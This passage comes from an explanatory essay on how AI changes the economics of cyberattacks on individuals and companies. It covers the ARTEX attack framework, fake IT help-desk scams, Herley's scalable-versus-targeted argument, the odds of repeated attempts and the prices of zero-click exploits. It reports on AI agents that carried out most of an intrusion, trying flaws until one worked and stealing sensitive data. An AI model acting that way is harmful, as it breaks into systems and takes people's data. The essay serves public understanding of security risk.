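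The campaign's entry points were therefore familiar. A private person's name or phone number played no reported part.

By the autumn of 2026, attackers could use an existing system of this kind, ARTEX, instead of building their own. Its developer published it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI says ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns against several targets at once. The user supplies a target and access to a language model, which ARTEX does not include. In some intrusions, attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target.

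In one ARTEX campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers used a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. A customer who stored photographs with that service could have lost them to an attacker with little skill and no interest in that particular customer.

Beazley Security also investigated an intrusion in which AI agents carried out most of the attack. Using only known techniques, the agents tried several flaws until one let them in, then moved through the network and took sensitive data, keeping notes as they went. Agents need only computing time for this kind of persistence, which people find tedious.

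### Anyone, or one chosen person

In 2026, the attackers who came closest to relying on public information alone posed as IT support and persuaded employees to open remote-access sessions, which required no advanced technology. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) describes several of these cases, which Talos saw in the third quarter. Talos found no clear evidence that the attackers knew much about their victims beyond names and email addresses. One of the sessions led to ransomware.

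Public details and a user's approval were therefore enough to get into a company. But the people contacted had so little in common that Johnson, who wrote Talos's report, thinks the attackers were looking for any susceptible user. One victim had even called the attackers, after a fake browser warning displayed a support number. An attacker with a specific target, by contrast, has to succeed with that person.

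Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so it reaches far fewer. To earn as much, the targeted attacker has to identify in advance people who are worth far more than average. Herley argues that most people aren't worth the effort, which helps explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm.

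At the phishing costs given earlier, an attacker with $1,000 can reach about 59 people by researching and writing each message by hand, at $17 a person, or 25,000 people by having AI do the same work for four cents each. If the messages are equally convincing, an attacker working by hand has to earn about 425 times as much from each person contacted to make as much money as one using AI.

AI weakens Herley's argument, because criminals can now tailor messages at scale and use AI-written profiles of victims to help them see who is worth attacking. Joan's remaining protection is that she probably has less to steal than other people the same attacker could reach.

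The argument also applies only to attackers who want money. A jealous former partner wants only Joan's messages, and a government may want access to one activist's phone, whatever it costs. The existence of more profitable victims does not protect either target from attackers like these.

An attack that works on 0.1% of people claims about 1,000 victims if sent to a million people, but has only a one in 1,000 chance of working if sent only to Joan. The attacker would need about 693 independent attempts for an even chance of getting into her phone, since 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5. Likewise, the Cairn campaign's $50 per break-in was not the cost of getting into one chosen shop.

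Joan may still be in more danger from attackers who have never heard of her. If 50 campaigns like this reached her in a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 5%.

### Twenty attempts on the same person

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the formula used earlier for prompt injection gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

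Repeated attempts on one person are rarely independent, because the person has the same phone and habits each time. If Joan's phone has every update, the twentieth n-day exploit will fail for the same reason as the first. The table shows three groups of people, each with an average success rate of 5% per attempt.

| How the risk is spread | Chance that 20 attempts get into a random member's phone |
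|---|---|
| Everyone has a 5% chance at every attempt | 64% |
| Half can't be fooled, and half have a 10% chance at every attempt | 44% |
| One person in 20 always falls for it, and the rest never do | 5% |

A test that measures only the first attempt can't distinguish between these groups. Each person in the phishing experiments described earlier received one email, so we can't tell from the click rates how Joan would respond to the twentieth.

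Failed attempts can also change the odds of later ones. If Joan reports a suspicious message, Calder Timber may warn everyone, making later attempts less likely to work. But if she opens a page that fails to infect her phone, the attacker can often learn her browser and software version from the visit and choose a better exploit next time.

An attacker can make the attempts more independent by varying the method. A software flaw, a call to the target's mobile operator and a password from an old leak have little in common, so a defence against one may not stop the others. AI agents are well suited to this because they can try unrelated methods without the attacker having to master each one.

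An attacker can also target 20 people instead of one. If each of 20 people at Calder Timber has a 5% chance of approving a fake IT request, and nobody warns the others, the chance that at least one approves it is 64%. An attacker who only needs to get into the company has much better odds than one who must deceive Joan specifically, even though both may start with the same email addresses. Once in, the attacker could write to Joan from a colleague's real account.

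### What a chosen phone costs

A zero-click exploit doesn't depend on Joan's habits, and buyers pay a great deal for one. In August 2025, Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $20 million for a way to take over any smartphone with a text message. That October, Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for reporting an attack comparable to commercial spyware, with bonuses that could bring the total above $5 million.

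These are the highest prices each buyer offered, and actual sale prices are mostly secret. Apple pays so that it can fix the flaw, while a broker pays for an exploit that will keep working in secret, which is worth more to customers who want to use it.

An exploit costs less per target when an attacker uses it against more people. The table shows the cost per target for different numbers of targets, first at an assumed price of $5 million and then at $500,000, which assumes AI has made the exploit ten times cheaper.

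| Number of targets | Cost per target at $5 million | Cost per target at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $50 |

An attacker targeting only Joan would still have to pay $500,000 for an exploit after a 90% fall in price. A criminal group that used the same exploit on 10,000 people would pay $50 per person. Joan is therefore more likely to be attacked with an expensive exploit as one of many victims, as owners of outdated iPhones were when criminals got hold of Coruna. But each additional target makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack and that the phone's maker will fix the flaw.

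It is unclear how far AI will lower these prices, because labour may already be a small part of them. Google Project Zero spent about 11 person-weeks writing its two exploits for the Pixel 9. At an assumed $5,000 a week, that work would cost $55,000, not counting the weeks of preparation or the researchers' rare skills. Much of a multimillion-dollar price probably reflects scarcity, secrecy and reliability across many phone models. AI could reduce the scarcity by letting more people build such exploits, as Calif's small team did with WeWorm.

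AI also helps the companies that fix flaws, which could push exploit prices up. According to Beazley Security, software makers are using AI to find flaws in their own code faster than ever, and Microsoft released more than 900 fixes in September 2026, compared with the usual 50 to 150 a month. A fix can make an exploit worthless overnight, so a buyer who expects an exploit to last two months instead of a year will pay less for it but will need replacements more often.

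For an attacker with a modest budget, AI has lowered the cost of persuasion much more clearly than the cost of a zero-click attack. A stranger who wanted to get into Joan's laptop for less than $100 would probably try persuasion first.
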